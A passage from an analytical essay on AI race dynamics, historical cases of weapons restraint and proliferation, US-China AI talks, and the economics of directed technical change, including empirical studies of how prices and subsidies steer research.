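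Beliefs about danger have a similar effect. If a disaster would be worth −6 to the state that builds alone, a 10 per cent risk of one is enough to remove the temptation to build, since 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the winner's gain over the loser and the uncertainty of the technology vary. The paper argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

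*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies. In the model, they face a stag hunt when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, meaning each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But if the companies can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that another will stop first.

### How carefully will the winner build?

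*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that everyone is racing and models how much care the winner will take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner's precaution level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that affects everybody.

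A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4. If the leader chose precautions of 0.8, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.6. Winning would be worth almost 0.6 to the other team, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.48, so it would cut corners and win. The leader can prevent this by reducing its own precautions to 0.5, where the other team no longer gains by undercutting it, but the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

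*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information about each other's progress also increases it, because two teams that discover they are almost level will cut their precautions to almost nothing.

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck and varies how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. It models states adopting a dangerous military technology. Each state may know no one's capabilities, only its own, or everyone's. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information can raise or lower the danger, because states compete less when they learn that their capabilities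 are far apart and harder when they learn that they are close.

These results do not show that inspections are dangerous. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped gives a government a reason to stop as well, whereas a spy's report that the rival is three months behind gives it a reason to hurry.

The state that is behind may also be the one to worry about. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait until they know how to use a technology safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker one avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, but this restraint can fail when they are highly hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from a laboratory game, though this is weak evidence about governments.

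### The bomb after Germany's defeat

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists feared a German one. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb could not be built in time to affect the war. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because his reason for being there no longer applied. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they worked even faster after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test.

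So rivalry got the project started, even though the race was mostly imaginary. Rivalry is a weaker explanation of why the project continued. Nobody seriously expected a Japanese bomb. But the United States was still at war with Japan, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent most of two billion dollars. In the game's terms, good intelligence had removed the fear of abstaining alone, but building alone was still attractive. Hughes's idea of momentum also fits, since stopping by then would have meant telling over 100,000 workers and many generals that the project had been unnecessary.

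### The hydrogen bomb debate

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to start a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop one. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

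President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said that this left no choice. But their ability to build the bomb did not show whether they would have kept a pledge not to, and nobody had asked them for one. The United States tested a full-scale thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage bomb in 1955.

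Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on. Soviet scientists had been working on the problem since before Truman's decision. This is strong evidence that a pledge would have failed while Stalin was alive, which fits Dafoe's theory.

However, the physicist Herbert York, who had worked on the American bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would have been fairly safe. The United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. If he was right, abstaining alone was much better than the 0 in the table, and Truman had more choice than he thought. Waiting a few years would also have postponed the decision until after Stalin's death in 1953, though we can't know what his successors would have done.

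### Germ weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The decision meets the four conditions for a real case of restraint. The weapons were feasible, and trials in the Pacific had suggested they could affect very large areas. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Cost wasn't the obstacle, and the policy has lasted more than fifty years.

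It helped that the military advantage of biological weapons was doubtful. Germs act slowly and spread unpredictably, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson also warned the government that developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly benefit countries that couldn't afford expensive ones.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspection, and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States that year, said his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

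Dafoe's theory explains the American decision better than the Soviet one. The Soviet programme produced no visible success for anyone to copy, and it couldn't deter enemies who didn't know about it. Suspicion and a large organisation with a budget kept it going more than military usefulness did. When the Americans learned of it, they didn't start building germ weapons again. Competition therefore didn't force both states into the same behaviour, which counts against determinism. But a single programme may be enough to cause a catastrophe if its pathogen is deadly enough.

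### Why only nine?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Sixty years later there were nine. Sweden worked towards a bomb but gave up in the 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea stopped their weapons programmes under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, agreed that year to inspect each other.

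In his forecast, Kennedy assumed that states would have to copy their rivals. Many didn't, partly because an ally with nuclear weapons had promised to defend them, so they had less to lose by going without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, added inspections and gave members access to civilian nuclear technology. Its effect is hard to judge because the countries most willing to sign were often those that least wanted a bomb. Inspectors also missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

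This record is good evidence that states can limit the spread of a weapon even when it offers an enormous advantage. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have prevented the first one from being built. Limiting the spread was possible partly because bombs require large plants that inspectors and satellites can find.

### Who decided that missiles should be accurate?

Even where rivalry makes a weapon very likely, it may leave open how dangerous the weapon will be. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, describes one example. Half the warheads from the first American intercontinental missiles would have landed more than a mile from their targets. By the MX missile of 1986, half would have landed within about a hundred metres. MacKenzie argued that this improvement resulted from a long campaign by particular laboratories,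 companies and officers, rather than from ordinary technical progress.

Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory at MIT developed inertial guidance, was its main advocate. Inertial guidance uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a missile's movement without any outside signal. Draper wanted ever greater accuracy, and so did parts of the Air Force, which wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy cared less about accuracy because its early submarine missiles were meant for retaliating against cities, which are large targets. Airliners also used inertial guidance, but airlines were satisfied once the systems drifted by only about a mile an hour, and manufacturers then competed on price and reliability rather than accuracy.

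The same technology stopped improving in one setting and kept improving in another because different customers wanted different things. A missile that can destroy a city deters an attack, but one that can destroy other missiles makes it more tempting to strike first, which is the danger in Bostrom's "safe first strike" case. Governments could have had the first capability without paying for the second.

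Rivalry still made the choice to build accurate missiles harder to reverse once one side had made it, because accurate American missiles gave Soviet planners a reason to want their own. MacKenzie's evidence weakens the claim that competition leads states to the one best weapon, since people first had to decide what "best" meant.

### The United States and China

American officials now describe artificial intelligence as this kind of rivalry. President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

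Such talk can help create the race it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, warning that the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation harder. In the stag hunt, a government that hears its rival talk about winning has good reason to lower its estimate of *p*. If that estimate falls below one half, the government will race even if both governments would rather not.

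The "missile gap" is a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Talk was only one cause of this buildup, however, and the rivalry with China is also more than talk. Companies in both countries would compete for customers even if neither president ever mentioned AI.

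The Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own, though he thinks they are many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) had predicted that more restrictions would push the country towards self-sufficiency.

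The model by Armstrong and his co-authors gives some support to Bessent's wish to stay ahead, since a larger lead allows more caution. But restrictions can increase enmity as well as the lead. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's precautions fall from 0.5 to 0.375, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but a defender of the restrictions has to show that they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. The leader must also be willing to use its lead to take more precautions.

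The United States and China have been talking as well as competing. In September, their officials prepared for the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office, according to Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

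After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

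Earlier talks had achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies able to evaluate models and follow up on decisions.

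A channel for reporting accidents is still useful, because neither side gains from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It doesn't require either country to give anything up, which is probably why they could agree on it. A limit on military AI would require more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nor has either explained which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test is detectable from thousands of miles away. It is much harder to detect whether an officer considered a strike carefully or just approved what the software recommended.

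## Why would prices and subsidies change what gets invented?

Manufacturers stopped making airliners' guidance systems more accurate because airlines wouldn't pay for it, while missile guidance kept improving because the Air Force would. Economists explain such cases with the theory of directed technical change, in which research moves toward the fields where prices, market size, policy and past knowledge make invention most profitable. If the theory is right, governments can influence which technologies people develop without banning any of them.

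The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input such as labour becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) quotes his claim that such invention is "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive".

W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that high wages give firms no special reason to save labour, because they want to cut any cost. Even after wages rise, a firm will like a machine that saves £100 of fuel as much as one that saves £100 of labour.

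Charles Kennedy argued in 1964 that the kind of invention a firm should pursue depends on how much it spends on each input. Suppose wages make up 70 per cent of its costs and fuel 30 per cent, and the same research effort could cut the use of either labour or fuel by a tenth. Saving labour would reduce total costs by 7 per cent and saving fuel by only 3 per cent, so the firm should look for ways to save labour.

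But higher wages don't always mean more spending on labour, because the firm may employ fewer people. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose the price of one input doubles relative to the other. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 29 per cent less of it relative to the other input, and relative spending on it rises by 41 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, they use 75 per cent less and relative spending halves. By Kennedy's reasoning, then, Hicks was right only about inputs that are hard to replace.

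### Price and market size

Kennedy's model left out the inventors' own profits. An invention costs the same to develop however many people use it, so if competition drives the price of a new machine down to the cost of building it, nobody recovers the cost of the research. Acemoglu says economists in the 1960s lacked the tools to deal with this, and assumed that firms would cut costs as fast as they could.

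Acemoglu filled the gap in a 1998 paper on skilled workers and, more generally, in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). In his theory, separate companies invent machines and have a monopoly on selling them. A company's profit depends on two things:

- The price effect: a machine is worth more if the goods it helps to make are expensive. This favours inventions for scarce inputs.
- The market size effect: a machine earns more if more people can use it. This favours inventions for abundant inputs.

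The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger. If the number of graduates in the workforce doubles, the goods they make become cheaper, but there are more workers to use machines designed for them. According to Acemoglu's lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth*, research shifts toward raising graduates' productivity if the elasticity between them and other workers is above 1, and away from it if the elasticity is below 1.

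### Clean and dirty research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to pollution. Their economy has a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. Each year every scientist chooses one of the two fields and has a fixed chance of improving a machine in it by a fixed percentage. Success brings a patent that lasts for one period. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

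*R* = *E* × *P*ᵏ × *L* × *A*

Each capital letter is a ratio, with the clean figure divided by the dirty one:

- *R* is the profit a scientist can expect.
- *E* is research productivity, the chance that a scientist's project succeeds.
- *P* is the price of the input. The exponent *k* is 1/(1 − *α*), where *α* is the share of each input's revenue that goes to machines.
- *L* is the number of workers producing the input, who are the market for new machines.
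- *A* is accumulated knowledge, which the model measures by the average quality of the field's machines at the end of the previous year.

Scientists choose clean research if *R* is above 1 and dirty research if it is below 1.

The last term, *A*, creates lock-in. Scientists improve existing machines by a percentage, so the same success is worth more in a field whose machines are already good. Their work then makes the field more attractive to the next year's scientists. The backward field's product is expensive, which encourages research there, but this price effect only roughly cancels the leading field's advantage in knowledge. Market size therefore determines which field attracts research. When the two inputs are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, the better machines also attract more workers, which gives the leading field the larger market. Without any policy, all research in this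 economy stays dirty and pollution eventually causes an environmental disaster.

In Arthur's model, buyers get locked in to whichever technology happens to get ahead in sales. Here the lock-in affects what scientists work on, so the neglected technology also stops improving.

### How long must a subsidy last?

Suppose that dirty knowledge is four times clean knowledge and that research is equally likely to succeed in either field. Let *α* be one third and the elasticity of substitution 2.5, which makes the arithmetic simple:

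| Term | Clean relative to dirty | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *E* | 1 | Research is equally productive in both fields |
| *P*ᵏ | 4 | The clean input costs about 2.5 times as much, and *k* is 1.5 |
| *L* | ¼ | The clean field has a quarter as many workers |
| *A* | ¼ | The clean field has a quarter of the knowledge |
| *R* | ¼ | The product of the four terms |

With these numbers, relative profit follows the relative stock of knowledge. Dirty research is four times as profitable, so a subsidy has to more than quadruple the profit from clean research to attract scientists. Once it does, they all switch. If clean knowledge then grows at 10 per cent a year from a starting level of 1 and dirty knowledge stays at 4, clean knowledge reaches 3.8 after 14 years and 4.18 after 15. The subsidy must therefore last about 15 years, after which clean research is more profitable without it.

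If the government ends the subsidy after 10 years, clean knowledge will have reached only 2.59, scientists will go back to dirty research, and the gap will widen again. Starting late is also expensive. If dirty knowledge grows at 10 per cent a year for another decade before the subsidy begins, it will be more than ten times clean knowledge, and the subsidy will have to last about 25 years.

Acemoglu and colleagues also measure the growth lost by switching to clean research. In this example, total output is proportional to the sum of the two stocks, which starts at 5. One more year of dirty research would raise the sum to 5.4, but clean research would need four years to do the same because it improves the less important technology. After a ten-year delay, clean research would need eight years.

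A temporary subsidy is enough only if the inputs are close substitutes, which in this model means an elasticity of at least 1/(1 − *α*), or 1.5 here. Between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still redirects research permanently, but use of the dirty input keeps rising as the economy grows, so the government has to keep intervening. Below 1, the inputs are complements, like an engine and its fuel. Scientists then move to whichever field is behind, so there is no lock-in, but a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect either. In that case, the economy in the model can avoid disaster only if it stops growing.

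A tax on the dirty input also redirects research. With the numbers above, a tax of just over 74 per cent would do as much as quadrupling the profit from clean research. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining the tax with a research subsidy, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would be higher than controlling pollution requires. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, explain why even a tax that fully charged for pollution would leave too little clean research. Inventors aren't paid for the help they give to later inventors, and in a new field most of an invention's benefit comes from the later inventions it helps produce.

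The 15-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that the number of scientists is fixed, so that every additional clean researcher means one fewer dirty researcher. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous warn that this assumption is not harmless. If the subsidy instead recruited new people, and dirty knowledge also kept growing at 10 per cent a year, clean knowledge would never catch up. Ideas that spread between the fields help clean knowledge catch up, because the field that is behind can borrow from the leader. Lennox and Witajewski (2014), in *Directed Technical Change With Capital-Embodied Technologies*, find that clean research subsidies should be larger and last longer when the technology is built into long-lived capital, such as power stations, because switching makes the old equipment obsolete.

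A government might also try to make the two inputs easier to substitute for each other. Batteries do this by making solar power available at night. Feng and Lazkano (2025) add a subsidy for storage research to the model in *Energy Storage and Clean Energy Transitions*. They find that, at an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, it can shorten the period in which clean research is subsidized. But they keep the elasticity fixed in each calculation, so their model leaves out the main reason to expect storage to help, which is that it makes the inputs easier to substitute.

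### Regrettable substitutes

The model has only two fields and assumes that everyone knows which is clean. *Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption using the Stockholm Convention. This treaty took effect in 2004 and banned or restricted twelve very toxic, long-lasting chemicals, including the insecticide DDT.

They collected over 90,000 patent applications from 1965 to 2014 that used chemicals similar to the banned ones, and ran toxicology software on the compounds in them. They called a patent "regrettable" if it contained at least one compound that the software predicted would be persistent and highly toxic. They compared these patents with patents on safer chemicals in unrelated fields, which the treaty should not have affected. After 2004, regrettable patents increased much more than the comparison group. The extra increase was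 about 150 per cent of their earlier yearly average worldwide, and 135 per cent in the United States.

Biggi and colleagues offer two explanations. Chemists know most about the kinds of molecule they already work with, which their companies' factories can make. Companies may also have complied with the treaty's wording by avoiding the twelve listed chemicals while ignoring its purpose.

The evidence that companies preferred dangerous replacements to safe ones is weaker than it first appears. The comparison group deliberately excludes safer chemicals from the fields with most of the regrettable patents, and patents on those chemicals may have increased too. The search covered only chemicals similar to the banned ones, so it would have missed a company that replaced an insecticide with a completely different way of controlling insects. A patent also doesn't show that anyone used the chemical.

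The finding is also consistent with the basic theory. A ban makes one option unprofitable, and the equation predicts that research will move to the most profitable option left, often the one closest to what people already know. But the finding undermines the usual policy advice, which is to penalise the dirty technology and let the market find a clean one. A ban on a list of dangerous virus experiments could go wrong in the same way if laboratories turned to the most similar unlisted experiment. A rule against making any virus that is both deadly and contagious would be harder to get round, but somebody would have to predict those properties before the experiment.

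Even a safer substitute can do harm by redirecting research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a model of the American shale gas boom in which cheap gas at first reduces emissions by replacing coal. But it also enlarges the market for better fossil-fuel power stations, which draws scientists away from clean energy, and emissions eventually rise.

### Does the theory fit a black ball?

Directed technical change explains how researchers divide their effort between rival technologies. This is useful for analysing pollution, where the damage depends on how much people use the dirty technology, but a black ball only has to be discovered once. In the model, every scientist leaves an unprofitable field. Real scientists also work out of curiosity, for prestige or on somebody else's grant, and a few of them may be enough to discover a black ball.

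Subsidies could still reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose a dangerous discovery has a 2 per cent chance of being made each year, and this chance is proportional to the research effort in its field. If subsidies elsewhere draw away 90 per cent of the effort, the yearly chance falls to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of the discovery within a century falls from 87 per cent to 18 per cent. Differential technological development requires changing the rates in this way, and directed technical change gives governments a way to do it. But the subsidy would have to continue unless the safer field became more profitable by itself, and existing knowledge would remain. In the worked example, dirty knowledge is still at 4 when the subsidy ends, and the economy's use of the dirty input has fallen by only 28 per cent.

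The theory also assumes that researchers are aiming at the thing they invent. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to make mice infertile for pest control, they had accidentally made a mousepox virus so deadly that it killed even vaccinated mice. A tax on deadly viruses would not have discouraged them, because they weren't planning to make one. Similarly, factories produce dioxins, which the Stockholm Convention also covered, as unwanted by-products of making other chemicals. Biggi and colleagues found that regrettable patents related to dioxins and similar by-products rose by only 12 per cent after the treaty, compared with 401 per cent for the insecticide dieldrin. They suggest that companies had less need to look for alternatives to something they had never set out to make. Taxes and subsidies can reduce dangerous by-products only by changing the research or production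 that leads to them, so a government has to identify those activities.

Solar panels can replace coal power because people who use coal power mostly want electricity. But some dangerous technologies have no safer substitute, or are used alongside something valuable. Vaccine researchers, for example, need synthetic DNA, so a subsidy for vaccines enlarges the market for faster DNA synthesis machines. The subsidy could therefore speed up both vaccines and the machines, whose development Bostrom would rather not hurry.

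Buyers want other technologies because they are dangerous, and would have no use for a harmless version. Private demand is less worrying because the market is small. Even if 8,000 people in the world would like to destroy civilization, few companies would pay for research to serve them. Governments are much better customers for weapons, and they often pay more when a rival makes progress. Protective research can reduce this demand, since a germ weapon is less useful against a country with a good vaccine. But a government can't tax weapons research in a rival state, and it has little reason to discourage research it funds.

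## How strongly do prices and subsidies redirect research in practice?

In the model of clean and dirty research, every scientist moves to whichever field pays better. Real researchers have spent years training for one field and may be attached to it, so economists have to measure how much they respond to prices and subsidies.

The effect of prices and subsidies on research is hard to measure because governments and companies tend to fund fields that already look promising. If solar research gets more money and then produces more patents, the money may have caused the patents, or an earlier breakthrough may have led to both. Good studies therefore use a change in prices or funding that is unrelated to the science, such as a rise in oil prices caused by a war. Most measure research by counting patents, because patent offices sort inventions into fine categories and keep records going back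 many decades.

### Energy prices

The oil shocks of the 1970s are the classic case. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, compared energy prices in the United States with the country's patents on energy technologies from 1970 to 1994. The long-run elasticity was about 0.35, so a lasting 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually raised these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5 per cent.

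In an earlier draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (1999) explains that he used shares instead of raw numbers because American inventors' patent applications fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to under 32,000 in 1985. A raw count would have mixed up the effect of energy prices with this general decline. He also noticed that patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He attributes this to diminishing returns, since researchers had already made the easier improvements.

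The main weakness of Popp's study is that it relies on only one country's history. The oil shocks also made Americans anxious about depending on foreign oil, and this anxiety may have encouraged some of the research he attributes to prices.

*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined car companies' patents across 80 countries. This gave it more variation to study, because fuel taxes differ greatly between countries. When companies faced higher fuel prices, they patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion technology. Companies also tended to stay with the kind of technology they had patented before, as the theory's account of lock-in predicts.

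Popp (2019), in *Environmental policy and innovation*, a review of the field, gives the elasticity for clean patents in the study by Aghion and his co-authors as about 0.98. It falls to between 0.4 and 0.6 if the count includes patents on making combustion engines more efficient, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as clean. Nobody can observe the fuel price a company expects its customers to pay, so Aghion and his co-authors also had to infer it from the countries where the company had patented, which may be a poor guide to where it planned to sell cars.

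Popp's review also covers a study by Crabb and Johnson of American patents on fuel-efficient cars between 1980 and 1999. They estimated that patenting had an elasticity of only 0.24 with respect to oil prices, and found that fuel economy standards had no effect of their own.

### Do inventors change fields?

A car company can get more electric-car patents by hiring new people, by getting more inventions out of its current battery engineers, or by moving its engine designers to batteries, and only the last of these takes anyone away from engines.

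Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, followed individual inventors to see which of these happens in electricity generation. They used differences in natural gas prices between countries and over time. The largest differences came from the shale boom, which made gas much cheaper in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere, because companies couldn't yet export much of it. Cheap gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power less competitive, so inventors have less reason to improve them.

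Dugoua and Gerarden's 2023 working paper covers 110,454 inventors who had at least one clean patent. A 10 per cent rise in the gas price led these inventors to produce about 5 per cent more clean patents. Dugoua and Gerarden then estimated the effect of a carbon price of $51 a tonne, which would raise the price of gas by 54 per cent. Over ten years, clean patenting would be 26 per cent higher, and the extra patents would come from these groups:

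| Inventors | Share of the extra clean patents |
| --- | --- |
| Already had clean patents | 71 per cent |
| Had never patented anything | 23 per cent |
| Had worked only on fossil fuels, efficiency or biomass within energy | 7 per cent |
| Had patented only outside energy | About −1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero |

So hardly any of the increase comes from people switching fields. Higher gas prices mostly make the clean field more productive and bring in some newcomers, whereas in the model a fixed pool of scientists moves from one field to the other.

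Fossil-fuel research may still have declined. Dugoua and Gerarden measured who entered clean research, so they would not have detected an inventor who stopped patenting altogether. Their estimates are also less precise than "about 5 per cent" suggests. When they use only the price changes caused by shale gas, the elasticity ranges from 0.16 to 0.96, depending on how they weight the patents and whether they account for an inventor's career stage.

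### Subsidies for solar power and electric cars

In *Directed Technical Change and Renewable Energies*, a working paper for a Swedish government agency, Baum, Lööf and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of encouraging solar research. They use about 7,000 patents from more than 2,000 firms in 12 European countries, and infer each firm's exposure to national policies from where it has patented. Firms patented more solar technology when they were more exposed to high electricity prices and to research subsidies for solar power. They patented slightly less when they were more exposed to feed-in tariffs, which guarantee producers a price for solar electricity.

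The size of the subsidy effect is unclear. Baum and his co-authors say that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's exposure to subsidies is associated with about 0.10 more solar patents a year. But multiplying the coefficient in their preferred model (0.097) by the standard deviation (0.27) gives only 0.026. Even that would be a large effect, because firms in their sample average 0.022 solar patents a year.

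Another problem is that the paper's conclusion lists direct public investment among the most effective policies, although the estimated effect of such investment in the preferred model is almost exactly zero. The summary statistics for public investment in solar power are also identical to those for solar patents, presumably by mistake. The paper describes its results as associations, not proven causes. It is therefore only weak evidence about how well subsidies work, and weaker still about which policy works best. According to *Environmental Policies and directed technological change*, by Gugler, Szücs and Wiedenhofer, Palage and colleagues (2019) found that feed-in tariffs increased solar patenting in 13 countries.

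Gugler and colleagues studied green patents in many industries across Europe, the United States and Canada. They found that doubling environmental taxes raised green patenting by 6.7 per cent, doubling state research subsidies by 9 per cent, and doubling the strictness of regulation by 16.4 per cent. These are small responses to very large changes in policy, and they are averages over very different industries. The policies also partly replace each other, since research subsidies seemed to work less well alongside regulation.

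Research on electric cars responds more strongly. In *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2024) used the fact that governments subsidised some models much more than others. A company with better technology sells more cars and therefore collects more subsidies, even if the subsidies have no effect on its research, so they predicted each company's sales from outside influences on demand. They found that 10 per cent more subsidy led carmakers and battery companies to patent about 4 per cent more electric-car technology. This estimate depends on how well their model predicts sales.

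Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that electric-car policies affected patents for petrol cars, but Aghion and his co-authors found that higher fuel prices reduced combustion-engine patents. One possible reason is that a fuel tax makes every petrol car more expensive to run, whereas a subsidy for electric cars lets a company keep improving its petrol cars for other buyers. Two studies of different periods can't settle this, but they give reason to doubt that a government can shrink a dangerous field just by paying for a safer one.

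### Medicines

Drug research has some of the best natural experiments because governments and demographic changes can alter the market for a treatment without altering the science behind it. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers. As this unusually large generation aged, the market shrank for drugs that mainly young people take and grew for those that middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn compared 33 categories of drugs from 1970 to 2000 and found that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs.

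That is a very large response, and later work has not found one as large. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois and colleagues, 2015) used newer sales data and estimated an elasticity of 0.23, about one-seventeenth as large. The baby-boom approach has two weaknesses. Because populations age slowly and predictably, companies could have started work long before the market grew. Knowledge of the diseases of middle age may also have improved over the same years for other reasons.

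In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Amy Finkelstein studied changes that were more sudden. In the late 1980s the United States began protecting makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 its public insurance programme for older people began covering flu vaccines. Each policy made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable. The number of clinical trials of new vaccines for those diseases rose about two and a half times, relative to similar diseases that the policies didn't affect.

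Finkelstein found no matching increase in earlier stages of research. Companies seem to have tested existing ideas rather than looked for new ones. The study covered only three policies and a handful of diseases, so this could be peculiar to the vaccine industry. But if the pattern is general, prices have more influence over whether a company develops a discovery than over whether anyone makes the discovery at all. A weapon that requires years of development would then be easier to discourage than a recipe that is dangerous as soon as somebody finds it.

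In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams examined research that patent rules discourage by accident. Drug companies usually apply for a patent before they start clinical trials, so a long trial uses up much of the time in which they can sell the drug without competition. Patients with early-stage cancer often live for many years, so it takes a long time to show that a drug extends their lives. Between 1973 and 2011 there were about 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, but only about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread.

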